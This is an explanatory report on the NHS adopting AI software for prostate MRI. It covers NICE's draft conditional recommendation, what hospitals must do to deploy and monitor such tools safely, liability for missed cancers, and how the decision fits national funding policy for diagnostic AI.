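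The NHS pilot of Pi would provide by far the most British data. It is one of seven pilots sharing £14 million, according to Digital Health, and radiologists will use the software for their reports and for decisions about next steps such as biopsy, active surveillance and treatment. If 35% of the men in the 10,000 scans had significant cancer, that would be enough men to estimate sensitivity to within about one percentage point. But a large sample doesn't reveal missed cancers, so the hospitals would also need to follow up men with clear scans.

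Digital Health and Pharmaceutical Technology described plans for the pilot but no results, and neither mentioned hospitals or patients without AI for comparison. Both said the software can detect 95% of cancers. That figure matches Pi's sensitivity in the study at six NHS hospitals but doesn't account for false alarms. If the 15 hospitals adopted Pi in random order, the pilot could measure Pi's effect on biopsies and waiting times much more convincingly than a count of 10,000 scans read with AI could.

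The March scope listed no ongoing studies of DeepHealth Prostate, ProstatID or QP-Prostate. Unless the companies have unlisted studies under way, they will need to find hospitals, agree a design and start collecting data soon after the final guidance appears.

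## What does a hospital have to do to use these tools safely?

Most of what the NHS knows about installing imaging AI comes from chest scans. In July 2023 NHS England launched a programme to put AI for chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 hospital trusts, which bought it through 12 regional imaging networks. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues studied ten of those networks in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), drawing on 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and other sessions, and 166 documents.

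The networks expected to have contracts by November 2023 and working software from December, but contracting alone took four to ten months longer, according to Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025). By June 2025, nearly two years after the launch, 43 of the 66 trusts were using the software.

Hospitals buying prostate software may be quicker than the chest programme was, since three of the five recommended products are already in use somewhere in the NHS and a single hospital has fewer people to consult than a network. But if they took as long, many would have little of NICE's two years left to collect data.

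### Choosing a product

The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) advises hospitals to first agree what problem they want to solve and consider whether something other than AI would solve it. A department whose scans wait for days needs different help from one whose radiologists disagree about scores of 3. The hospital then has to check that the product's approved purpose covers its problem.

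Before installing the software, a hospital should also record its performance, including its reporting times, its biopsy rate and the share of biopsies that find significant cancer. Without those figures, it cannot tell later whether anything improved. Seven of the ten networks struggled to supply such data quickly, often because the figures were in separate systems that staff had to link themselves.

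Comparing products is hard for people who don't work with AI. Each network in the chest programme received between four and nine bids. Some members of the selection panels told Ramsay and colleagues that they weren't confident they could tell the bids apart, and that some of the paperwork was too long and technical to help. Suppliers also took little account of local computer systems in their bids. A demonstration on the hospital's own system could show whether a product works with it before anyone signs a contract.

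Staff can also visit a hospital that already has the product. The Royal College of Radiologists' public register helps them find one, but its entry for Pi leaves blank the product version, the installation dates and the make of each hospital's PACS, details another hospital would particularly want to know.

### The contract

A contract should state how often the company will update the software, who will test each update, who will retrain staff and whom to call about an error. The College also advises hospitals to agree at the start how much it will cost, and how long it will take, to convert their data when the contract ends. This is the main protection against being locked in to one supplier, a risk NICE warns about. A hospital may not realise it is locked in until it tries to leave and cannot open years of old results without the company's viewer.

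In the chest programme, losing bidders caused some of the delay. Every network received queries from them, ranging from requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges. The networks also had no power to sign contracts for their member trusts. Some chose a lead trust to negotiate a contract that the others would adopt, while elsewhere each trust completed its own.

### Data protection and clinical safety

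Before any scan leaves the hospital's systems, staff must complete a data protection impact assessment, which sets out what personal data the software uses, where the data go and what could go wrong. If the scans go to the company's cloud servers, or its engineers can view them remotely to fix a fault, the hospital needs a data processing agreement. If those engineers work outside the UK and the European Economic Area, it also needs an international transfer agreement. NICE adds harder questions, such as who owns the data and whether someone could identify a patient from a scan after the hospital has removed his name.

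Hospitals also have to decide what to tell patients. Ramsay and colleagues found no formal requirement to tell them about such tools. Four networks planned to inform patients through posters, leaflets or the media, one would tell them only if they asked, and two had no plans to tell them. A man who isn't told could first learn about the AI from his medical record.

In England, the supplier must meet a clinical safety standard called DCB0129, and the hospital must meet a companion standard, DCB0160. The hospital keeps a hazard log, which lists ways the software might harm someone and what staff will do to prevent it. For example, the software might fail to process a scan from a man with a metal hip, and the radiologist might take the absence of marks as an all-clear. The hospital could reduce that risk by displaying a clear message on the screen that the software has not analysed the scan.

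Delays at this stage often happen because finished forms are waiting for a signature. Trusts in the chest programme had their own templates, many would not or could not accept anyone else's, and some committees rarely met. One trust sped up approval by having its clinical safety officer join a project meeting and go through the hazards there. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues recommend simpler approval processes in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2026).

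### Connecting the software

The software has to exchange information with both the PACS and the radiology information system (RIS), which handles requests, worklists and reports. Under the College's rules, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. releases guidance on integrating AI into radiology workflow*, the software should send its findings to each system in that system's standard format, and the analysis should be ready in the PACS before a radiologist starts reading the scan.

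If the results arrive late, the radiologist either reports without them or opens the scan again. If they reach only the PACS, the radiologist may see the software's marks, but the software cannot move an urgent scan up a list that the RIS controls. A scan can also fail to reach the software, perhaps because someone has renamed a set of images on the scanner. A daily count of scans sent and results returned would reveal this.

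Old equipment makes the work harder. NICE notes that many radiology departments struggle to meet even the minimum IT requirements for a modern service. In the chest programme, trusts in the same network often had different systems, so engineers had to repeat the connection at each one. One network avoided this because it had already standardised its systems. Another used the programme to move its trusts onto a common PACS, which delayed the AI project but should make later ones easier.

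Hospitals that send scans to outside reporting companies also have to check that the radiologists there can see the software's results. Otherwise, those patients' scans will be read without its help.

### Testing it on local scans

The College recommends that hospitals first run the software in "shadow mode", in which it analyses real scans but clinicians do not see the results. Staff then compare its findings with the radiologists' reports and biopsy results. They should also test it on old scans with known outcomes, including cancers that radiologists missed. If radiologists originally missed six of a hospital's 100 known significant cancers and the software flags three of those six, it might have raised detection by three percentage points.

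A test like this can reveal a serious fault, such as software that misreads images from one of the hospital's scanners, but it is too small to measure accuracy precisely. With 70 cancers and a measured sensitivity of 92%, the true figure could easily be six points higher or lower. The College sees the test as a check that the product works properly with local patients, staff and scanners, not as a new measurement of its accuracy.

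Shadow mode also doesn't show how radiologists respond to the software. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for introducing AI in radiology, therefore includes a limited trial between the offline test and full use. A hospital could start with two or three radiologists and compare the scores they give before and after seeing the software's marks.

### Training the people who will see the results

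The College advises radiologists to interpret each scan themselves before looking at the software's interpretation. Hospitals can encourage this by requiring an extra click to display the software's marks. Training should include scans where the software found something hard to spot, and others where it missed a cancer or raised a false alarm.

Radiologists also need to know what to do when the software gives no reason for a result. They have to go back to the images and decide whether these support it. NICE describes some algorithms as "black boxes" and warns that this can undermine confidence in them.

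In eight of the ten chest networks, the supplier trained a few "super users", who would then teach their colleagues. This may miss people who join later or work only occasional shifts. One trust could not restrict the AI results to trained staff because its system did not control access for individual users, so it decided to keep a training log. Small hospitals, which rely heavily on temporary consultants, would have to keep such a log up to date.

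Some senior clinicians in the chest programme asked who would be accountable if a patient's condition was missed. Ramsay and colleagues found that the training did not cover this. Most of the trusts were still preparing to use the software at the time, so the study could not show whether this concern affected how people used it.

### Why accuracy can change after launch

Performance drift is a change in a tool's accuracy over time. The weights in all seven products are fixed, but accuracy can still change if a company releases a new version or if the images or patients change.

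In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the College describes a case from breast screening. After a routine upgrade to the mammography system's software changed the images' contrast and processing, the AI flagged three times as many women as before, nearly half of those screened. The number flagged returned to normal once the AI had a new cut-off for the upgraded system, and it still found most of the cancers.

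Prostate software could drift in the same way, and a fall in its scores would be more dangerous and less obvious than a rise. At its cut-off of 3.5, Pi missed four of 78 patients with significant cancer in the six-hospital study and raised 57 false alarms. If a new scanner setting lowered every score by half a point, that cut-off would work as a cut-off of 4 did before the change, missing 12 patients and raising 35 false alarms. Radiologists might think the software had improved because it produced fewer alerts. If the setting instead raised every score by half a point, there would be 89 false alarms, and someone would probably complain.

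A department can watch for drift by counting how many scans the software flags each month. Suppose it scans 125 men a month and the software normally flags half of them. The monthly count would usually vary by chance between about 52 and 73. If an upgrade raised the rate to 65%, the software would flag about 81 men, and the change would be clear within a month. A rise to 55% would mean only about 69, which could be due to chance. The department would need around 400 scans, or just over three months, to begin to detect a change that small.

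The count shows that something has changed but not what. The radiologists' own scores, if they record them before seeing the software's, help to narrow it down:

| What the department sees | Likely explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The software flags more or fewer men, but radiologists' first scores stay the same | New software version, or new scanner or settings | Run a stored set of old scans through the new version; compare results by scanner |
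| Both change together | Different mix of patients | Look at referrals, ages and PSA levels |
| Radiologists' final scores follow the software's more and more often | Over-reliance, or software that has earned more trust | Compare changed scores with biopsy results |
| More scans come back without a result | Broken connection or changed scanning protocol | Compare scans sent with results returned |

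The College also suggests tracking how often the software and the radiologist disagree. In its example from chest X-rays, a rise in disagreements from 3% to 8% over two audits would lead to a review of those cases and closer monitoring. Small departments can track disagreements by hand. Biopsy results are a better check, because the radiologist may be the one who is wrong.

To investigate a change, the department needs to know which version was running on which day. English hospitals must by law keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation. MRI doesn't use ionising radiation, so the rule does not cover prostate MRI tools, but the College suggests listing them anyway. Staff should report harm or a near miss both through the hospital's own system and to the MHRA. In its 2024 guidance, the College says a hospital should stop using a product if there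 is a serious and immediate safety concern.

### Patients for whom the tools may work less well

Black men have a higher risk of prostate cancer and are more likely to get it young. Black men and men aged 40 or below may both be under-represented in the scans used to develop and test the software, so a Black man of 40 could belong to two under-represented groups.

There is little published evidence on how accurate the seven products are in these groups. For Pi, the closest evidence is a good result from a very small sample at the most ethnically diverse of the six hospitals, but that result covers patients of all backgrounds together. Accuracy can look good across a whole hospital and still be poor for a minority of its patients. For example, Siemens' syngo.via had an AUC of 0.813 across all 600 men in Hall's study, but its result was much weaker for those on active surveillance.

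Software can perform much worse for a small group of patients without much effect on its average results. Suppose a hospital scans 1,500 men a year, 60 of them Black, and 35% of each group have significant cancer. If the software's sensitivity were 92% for other men and 80% for Black men, the hospital would measure 91.5% overall. It would see only about 21 cancers a year in Black men, and would take 18 years to collect the 384 needed to measure sensitivity to within three points. Hospitals and companies therefore have to pool their data. The Royal College of Radiologists expects manufacturers to lead large studies of bias, with hospitals contributing, but accepts that privacy rules may leave companies without complete records of ethnicity.

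Even if the software were equally accurate for all men, its all-clear would be less reliable for those at higher risk. With 92% sensitivity and 70% specificity, about 6% of the men it cleared would have significant cancer if 35% of those scanned had it. If half had it, as in a higher-risk group, the figure would be about 10%. Radiologists and urologists would need to consider a man's background and family history before relying on a clear result.

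Part of the problem for men with metal hips is that researchers leave them out of studies. NICE notes that most modern joint replacements are safe in an MRI scanner, so these men can usually have the scan even if the software cannot analyse it properly. Its experts also expect the tools to work less well in men who have had pelvic treatment, which could include radiotherapy for another cancer, and in men with a very enlarged or inflamed prostate.

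Such patients could wait longer if the software sorts the queue. The College gives a hypothetical example in which an AI tool moves urgent head scans up the list, but only for adults. A child with bleeding in the brain waits several hours because staff assume that the tool has checked the scan. The hospital responds by automatically sending every child's head scan to the top of the list. A prostate service could do something similar with scans that the software cannot process, or at least keep them in their original place in the queue.

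NICE points out that some rural areas lack specialist radiologists, and that smaller centres may offer only the shorter scan without contrast. These places might gain most from AI, but they may also have fewer staff to install and monitor it.

Hospitals can ask about all this before they buy. In the chest programme, every network had to consider equality when it scored the bids. Interviewees told Ramsay and colleagues that doing so did not generally change which product won, and some called it "box-ticking". A hospital could make the check more rigorous by asking each company for results by age and ethnic group, and for the number of men each result is based on.

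### Who is responsible for a missed cancer?

NICE's scope lists legal liability as an open issue, including when the AI misses a cancer. England has no separate liability law for medical AI, so a patient would mainly rely on the ordinary law of negligence. He would normally claim against the hospital trust, which is responsible for its employees' mistakes at work, rather than against the radiologist.

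If the radiologist and the software both miss a tumour, a patient who sues for negligence has to show that the reading fell below a reasonable professional standard and that the delay harmed him. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. Since the Bolitho ruling of 1997, a court can reject those doctors' opinion if it is illogical. The claim could fail if competent radiologists would also have missed the tumour, or if finding it sooner would have made no difference.

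A clear result from the software would probably not excuse a radiologist's careless reading of the scan. Adrian Hayter of NICE told Healthcare Today that radiologists would still review the scan themselves before anyone made a decision about care. The College treats the software's findings as provisional until a trained person has checked them.

A radiologist who dismissed a correct warning from the software might face harder questions, because there would be a record of the warning. Dismissing a warning is not negligent in itself, since many are false alarms, but a short note of the reason would help the radiologist explain the decision. The trust could also be at fault, for example if it used the software on patients whom the instructions exclude, or ignored signs that the software's performance was changing over time.

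Manufacturers have a legal duty to monitor their products after sale, and regulations made in 2024 strengthened it. A patient could sue the manufacturer for negligence or try to claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products even if no one proves they were careless. It is unsettled whether software on its own counts as a product under that Act. A single missed cancer would not prove a defect, because no company promises to find them all. The trust may be able to recover some of its own costs under its contract with the supplier.

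It is still unclear how a court would judge a radiologist who worked with AI. Patients can also bring claims years after the scan, because the usual three-year limit may start only when they learn that a mistake could have harmed them. Hospitals therefore need to keep the software's original result and version number, since a later version might produce a different result from the same images.

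## How does the recommendation fit into NHS policy on diagnostic AI?

Since 2023, NICE has recommended AI products to the NHS on similar terms. Hospitals may use a product for a few years while its maker gathers evidence, but they must pay for it themselves. In 2026, NICE and the government opened another route, which can bring national funding. NICE is using that route for software that analyses prostate biopsies, but not for the prostate MRI software.

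### NICE's other decisions on AI

The table compares the prostate draft with NICE's other decisions. Most of the dates come from NICE's list of its AI guidance. The periods for radiotherapy planning and bowel polyps are those NICE proposed in its drafts.

| Use of the software | Date | Verdict | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting heart disease deaths from CT scans (CaRi-Heart) | March 2023 | Research only | Accuracy in UK patients; effect on treatment and health |
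| Planning radiotherapy | September 2023 | Nine tools for three years | How much staff must correct the outlines; time saved |
| Finding fractures on X-rays | January 2025 | Four tools while companies gather evidence; a fifth for research only | Benefits in everyday use |
| Finding bowel polyps | March 2026 | Six tools for four years; others for research only | Whether finding more polyps prevents cancer |
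| Analysing heart ultrasound for heart failure | May 2026 | Research only, for all four tools | Effect on the capacity of heart services |
| Finding prostate cancer on MRI | October 2026 (draft) | Five tools for two years; two for research only | Accuracy in everyday use; effect on biopsies and waits |
| CaRi-Heart, reassessed | December 2026 | Recommended for people who have the CT scan because of chest pain | No direct evidence that patients live longer |

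NICE has also used the early route to assess AI for chest X-rays (September 2023), possibly cancerous skin lesions (May 2025) and fractures in weakened spinal bones (October 2025).

The radiotherapy software outlines healthy organs on a scan so that staff can aim the radiation away from them. pharmaphorum's *AI can be used to speed up radiotherapy planning, says NICE* reported that the software could save 3 to 80 minutes per treatment plan. The Society of Radiographers described the radiotherapy guidance as the first from NICE to recommend AI as an aid to healthcare staff. One of the nine radiotherapy tools was from Siemens' AI-Rad Companion range, as is one of the five prostate tools.

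The evidence behind these conditional recommendations varies. NICE's *New AI tools could help save lives by spotting warning signs* reports that the bowel polyp committee saw clear evidence that the software helps doctors find more polyps. The prostate committee concluded only that the tools it assessed could make readings more accurate.

According to Practical Patient Care, the committee considered the fracture tools low risk because a health professional looks at each X-ray alongside the software. The radiology department then reviews the image independently, a second check that prostate scans usually don't get.

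NICE's draft recommendations can change before the final version. In its draft on bowel polyps, NICE asked for more research on the CADDIE tool. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* shows that the final version allows hospitals to use CADDIE along with the five tools already allowed in the draft. The same could happen with the prostate tools from hevi AI and mediaire, which NICE has so far restricted to research.

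The timing of earlier decisions is also consistent with final prostate guidance appearing in early 2027. NICE published its polyp guidance 14 weeks after the consultation closed. For CaRi-Heart, the gap was about eight weeks, counting from the planned closing date of 5 October 2026.

### Has NICE reassessed any conditional recommendation?

NICE does not appear to have completed a reassessment of any AI tool it recommended conditionally. In spring 2026, NICE listed new assessments of the radiotherapy and fracture tools as "awaiting development", with no publication date. If the final radiotherapy guidance kept the draft's three-year period, that period ended in September 2026. Hospitals that buy prostate software may therefore not learn whether NICE supports routine use until some time after their own two-year period ends.

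CaRi-Heart has completed the process, although NICE initially restricted it to research in 2023. The software analyses a CT scan of the heart's arteries for signs of inflammation in the surrounding fat, then combines the result with other risk factors to estimate the patient's long-term risk.

NICE's *Review decision* (2025) describes the evidence that led NICE to reconsider the software. Researchers followed 3,393 people in the UK and found that the software's risk score predicted deaths from heart disease, although it seemed to overestimate the risk in people with obstructed arteries. At four NHS trusts, clinicians chose treatment for 744 people, then read the software's report and changed their plans for 45% of them, mostly by starting a statin or raising the dose.

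Nobody had shown directly that these patients had fewer heart attacks. The company built an economic model that combined the changed decisions with the effect of statins in earlier trials, a method called linked evidence. At £700 per scan, the model gave a cost of £3,244 per QALY, well within what NICE has long regarded as good value. NICE cautioned that the benefit might be smaller in practice, because doctors had been prescribing statins more widely since the study.

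NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use* announced on 2 December 2026 that NICE had recommended software that uses CT scans to predict heart attack risk. About 300,000 people in England have this kind of scan each year. The centre, which helped to fund the research, says the software could prevent 12% of cardiac deaths among people who have the scan, based on modelling by the Oxford team that developed the technology.

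Makers of prostate software could copy part of this approach by comparing radiologists' biopsy advice before and after they see the software's marks. Linking any changes in that advice to patients' health would be harder. Large trials have measured what statins do for people at different levels of risk, but the benefit of finding an extra prostate cancer depends on whether that cancer would ever have caused harm.

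NICE may withdraw a conditional recommendation if the company does not gather the required evidence, whereas a product with a full recommendation no longer depends on its maker finishing a set of studies to keep its place in the NHS. Neither kind comes with funding if NICE issues it as ordinary health technology guidance, so hospitals that want CaRi-Heart may still have to pay for it from their own budgets.

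### AI for reading biopsies

If the 71-year-old man has a biopsy, another kind of AI might examine the samples. The laboratory would scan the slides, and the software would highlight, grade and measure any suspected cancer before a pathologist made the final decision. NICE's *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) sets out the scope for an appraisal of eight such products.

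NICE specifies that this project covers AI tools that interpret images of tissue samples. Digital Health's *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme* (2026) refers to "AI tools for identifying prostate and breast cancer", which could also describe the project on MRI scans.

The biopsy tools are going through a technology appraisal, so the NHS in England will normally have to fund any that NICE recommends. A man could then have AI help with his biopsy at any hospital with the necessary equipment, but he would get AI help with his MRI scan only if the hospital had chosen to buy a tool for it.

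In return for that funding, NICE will expect more evidence than it did for the MRI tools. Economists have to estimate the cost per QALY over a period long enough to capture all the important differences in costs and health. The scope also includes the cost of managing cancer after a missed diagnosis or overdiagnosis. The York group's model of the MRI tools may leave out part of that cost.

NICE can also consider a managed access arrangement, in which the NHS pays for a product for a limited time while researchers collect more evidence. This would resemble the two-year period proposed for the MRI tools, except that hospitals would not have to fund the product locally.

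A positive result is far from certain. In 2024, Health Technology Wales found too little evidence to support routine use of such software. By spring 2026, NICE had not set a publication date for the appraisal or a similar one on breast biopsies.

Some laboratories will not be ready to use AI on biopsies even if NICE recommends it. Of England's 27 pathology networks, 25 have begun to report from digital images, and about 80% of acute and specialist trusts use such images for at least some first diagnoses. But only about 51 trusts report more than half their cases this way. The others would need to report more cases from digital images before AI could examine most of their biopsies.

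Pathology has staffing problems much like those in radiology. In a 2025 census by the Royal College of Pathologists, 47% of pathologists were aged 50 or over, and 60% of consultants typically worked more than their contracted hours.

### What the new access programme pays for

The biopsy appraisals are part of the National HealthTech Access Programme, which NICE announced in February 2026. NICE said in *Accelerating innovation* that technology appraisals would also cover digital products from April 2026, putting them "on a legal par with medicines". The government wants to stop access to useful technologies from depending on where patients live.

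The programme is for a small number of products that could make a large difference to patients or relieve pressure on the NHS. Its other opening topic is the capsule sponge, a pill on a string that collects cells from the gullet to look for early signs of cancer. The health minister Zubir Ahmed called the programme "a clearer national route to funding and adoption" in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026).

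A conditional recommendation does not qualify a product for this funding. NICE says national funding can follow when it recommends a product through the programme, but it assessed the MRI tools outside the programme. They could still enter the programme later if NICE chooses to reassess them through a technology appraisal.

Past experience suggests that this will lead to uneven use. *Will the new National HealthTech Access Programme (NHAP) improve access*, a conference abstract, examines NICE's guidance on digital products since 2020, with three mental health products as case studies. It attributes the "postcode lottery" in access partly to the narrow scope of earlier funding schemes. The products it covers had positive guidance from NICE, and hospitals have even less reason to buy a product whose recommendation may lapse.

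The MedTech Funding Mandate, an earlier scheme, began in April 2021. NHS England limited it to selected products that NICE had recommended and that saved money. On present evidence, the prostate tools would struggle to meet the savings condition, because nobody has yet shown that they reduce biopsies enough to cover their cost.

### Approval to sell the software

Products on both of NICE's routes need a UKCA or CE mark. The MHRA, which oversees the system, is also a partner in the access programme, but NICE makes the recommendations.

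AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, DeepHealth Prostate and Prostate Intelligence have no UKCA mark and are sold in Britain under the European CE mark. If Britain stopped accepting the CE mark, their makers would need British approval to keep selling them there.

NICE's early-use assessment is for products that already have the approval they need, whereas its biopsy appraisal can include products still seeking it. Of the eight biopsy products, six have a CE mark, Mindpeak Prostate is in the process of getting one, and Qai Prostate Grade has none. NICE will issue guidance only in line with a product's CE marking, so the last two could not benefit from a recommendation until they were approved.

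The checks behind a CE mark depend on which EU law it was issued under. Three of the biopsy products have a CE mark under the current regulation for laboratory tests. The other three appear to have theirs under the older directive, which usually let a company certify this kind of software itself.

Britain's own rules may change further. If, during the two-year evidence-generation period, the government adopts the framework that the MHRA's national commission has recommended, companies may have to meet new MHRA requirements while still collecting data for NICE.

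### What the government is buying

On 10 June 2026 the government announced £28.1 million for AI and other digital technology in the NHS. Of this, £20 million will extend chest X-ray software from half of England's trusts to all of them by 2029 (Department of Health and Social Care, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, 2026). The other £8.1 million will pay for research on six technologies at 12 NHS trusts and one GP partnership in England and Scotland. These technologies are for conditions including heart failure, stroke, lung cancer, lung infections and tic disorders, but not prostate cancer. The 15-hospital pilot of Prostate Intelligence has separate funding.

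The Department calls the chest X-ray software "proven", but ministers have referred the same use of AI to NICE for the access programme, and NICE describes that referral as "subject to further evidence". Some of that evidence should come from trusts funded by the AI Diagnostic Fund, which the Department created with £21 million in 2023. NICE noted that these trusts would evaluate the software in use to fill gaps identified in its 2023 guidance.

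The government is paying to put chest X-ray AI into every trust before NICE has appraised it. NICE has proposed letting hospitals use the prostate MRI software, but the government has not offered to fund it nationally. This suggests that national funding depends on more than the strength of the evidence.

The government's main figure for speed comes from the Department, which reports that radiologists using the software analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days previously "for the most complex cases". Before AI, the average for all scans was probably already lower than the figure for complex ones, so the comparison does not show that waits have halved. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, nevertheless spoke of patients getting an answer "in four days instead of eight".

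On 3 November 2026 the government announced that the NHS had added 125 CT and MRI scanners between March 2024 and March 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (2026) reports that 107 of them went to community diagnostic centres, which offer tests outside the main hospitals. These centres did nearly 2.2 million CT and MRI scans in the year to March 2026, a million more than two years earlier. Some of those scans may have replaced hospital scans.

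The Department did not give a cost for the 125 scanners, but it put the cost of one new diagnostic centre, in Manchester and Trafford, at £19.2 million. That is almost as much as the government plans to spend on chest X-ray AI for the whole of England.

The November announcement also covers a different kind of AI, which helps the scanner produce a good image from less data. It is already on 54% of compatible NHS MRI scanners, and services that use it can do 14% more scans on average. Every trust will have the chance to install it by 2029, which could allow up to 162,000 more scans a year. It could shorten the 71-year-old man's wait for a scan, but it would not help the radiologist interpret the images.

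### Can AI make up for a shortage of radiologists?

Ministers argue that AI will help the NHS cope with rising demand. The health secretary, James Murray, said in June that the chest X-ray tools were "giving radiologists a sharper eye, cutting waiting times".

The Royal College of Radiologists is less optimistic about staffing. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, it responded to EDITH, a trial of AI-assisted mammogram reading in breast screening that was about to start recruiting. It welcomed the trial but warned that the technology would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The College's president, Stephen Harden, also welcomed the new scanners in November but stressed that the NHS needs the workforce to go with them.

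Few departments that use AI said in the College's census that it had reduced their workload, which supports the College's caution. The funding is also small. The £20 million for chest X-ray software has to last until 2029 and is less than 6% of what the NHS across the UK spent in 2025 alone on overtime, outside companies and temporary staff to report scans.

Breast screening may offer more scope for savings than prostate MRI. Two people normally read each NHS mammogram, so AI could in principle take over one of the readings. Prostate scans usually have only one reading, and NICE's draft does not allow AI to replace it.
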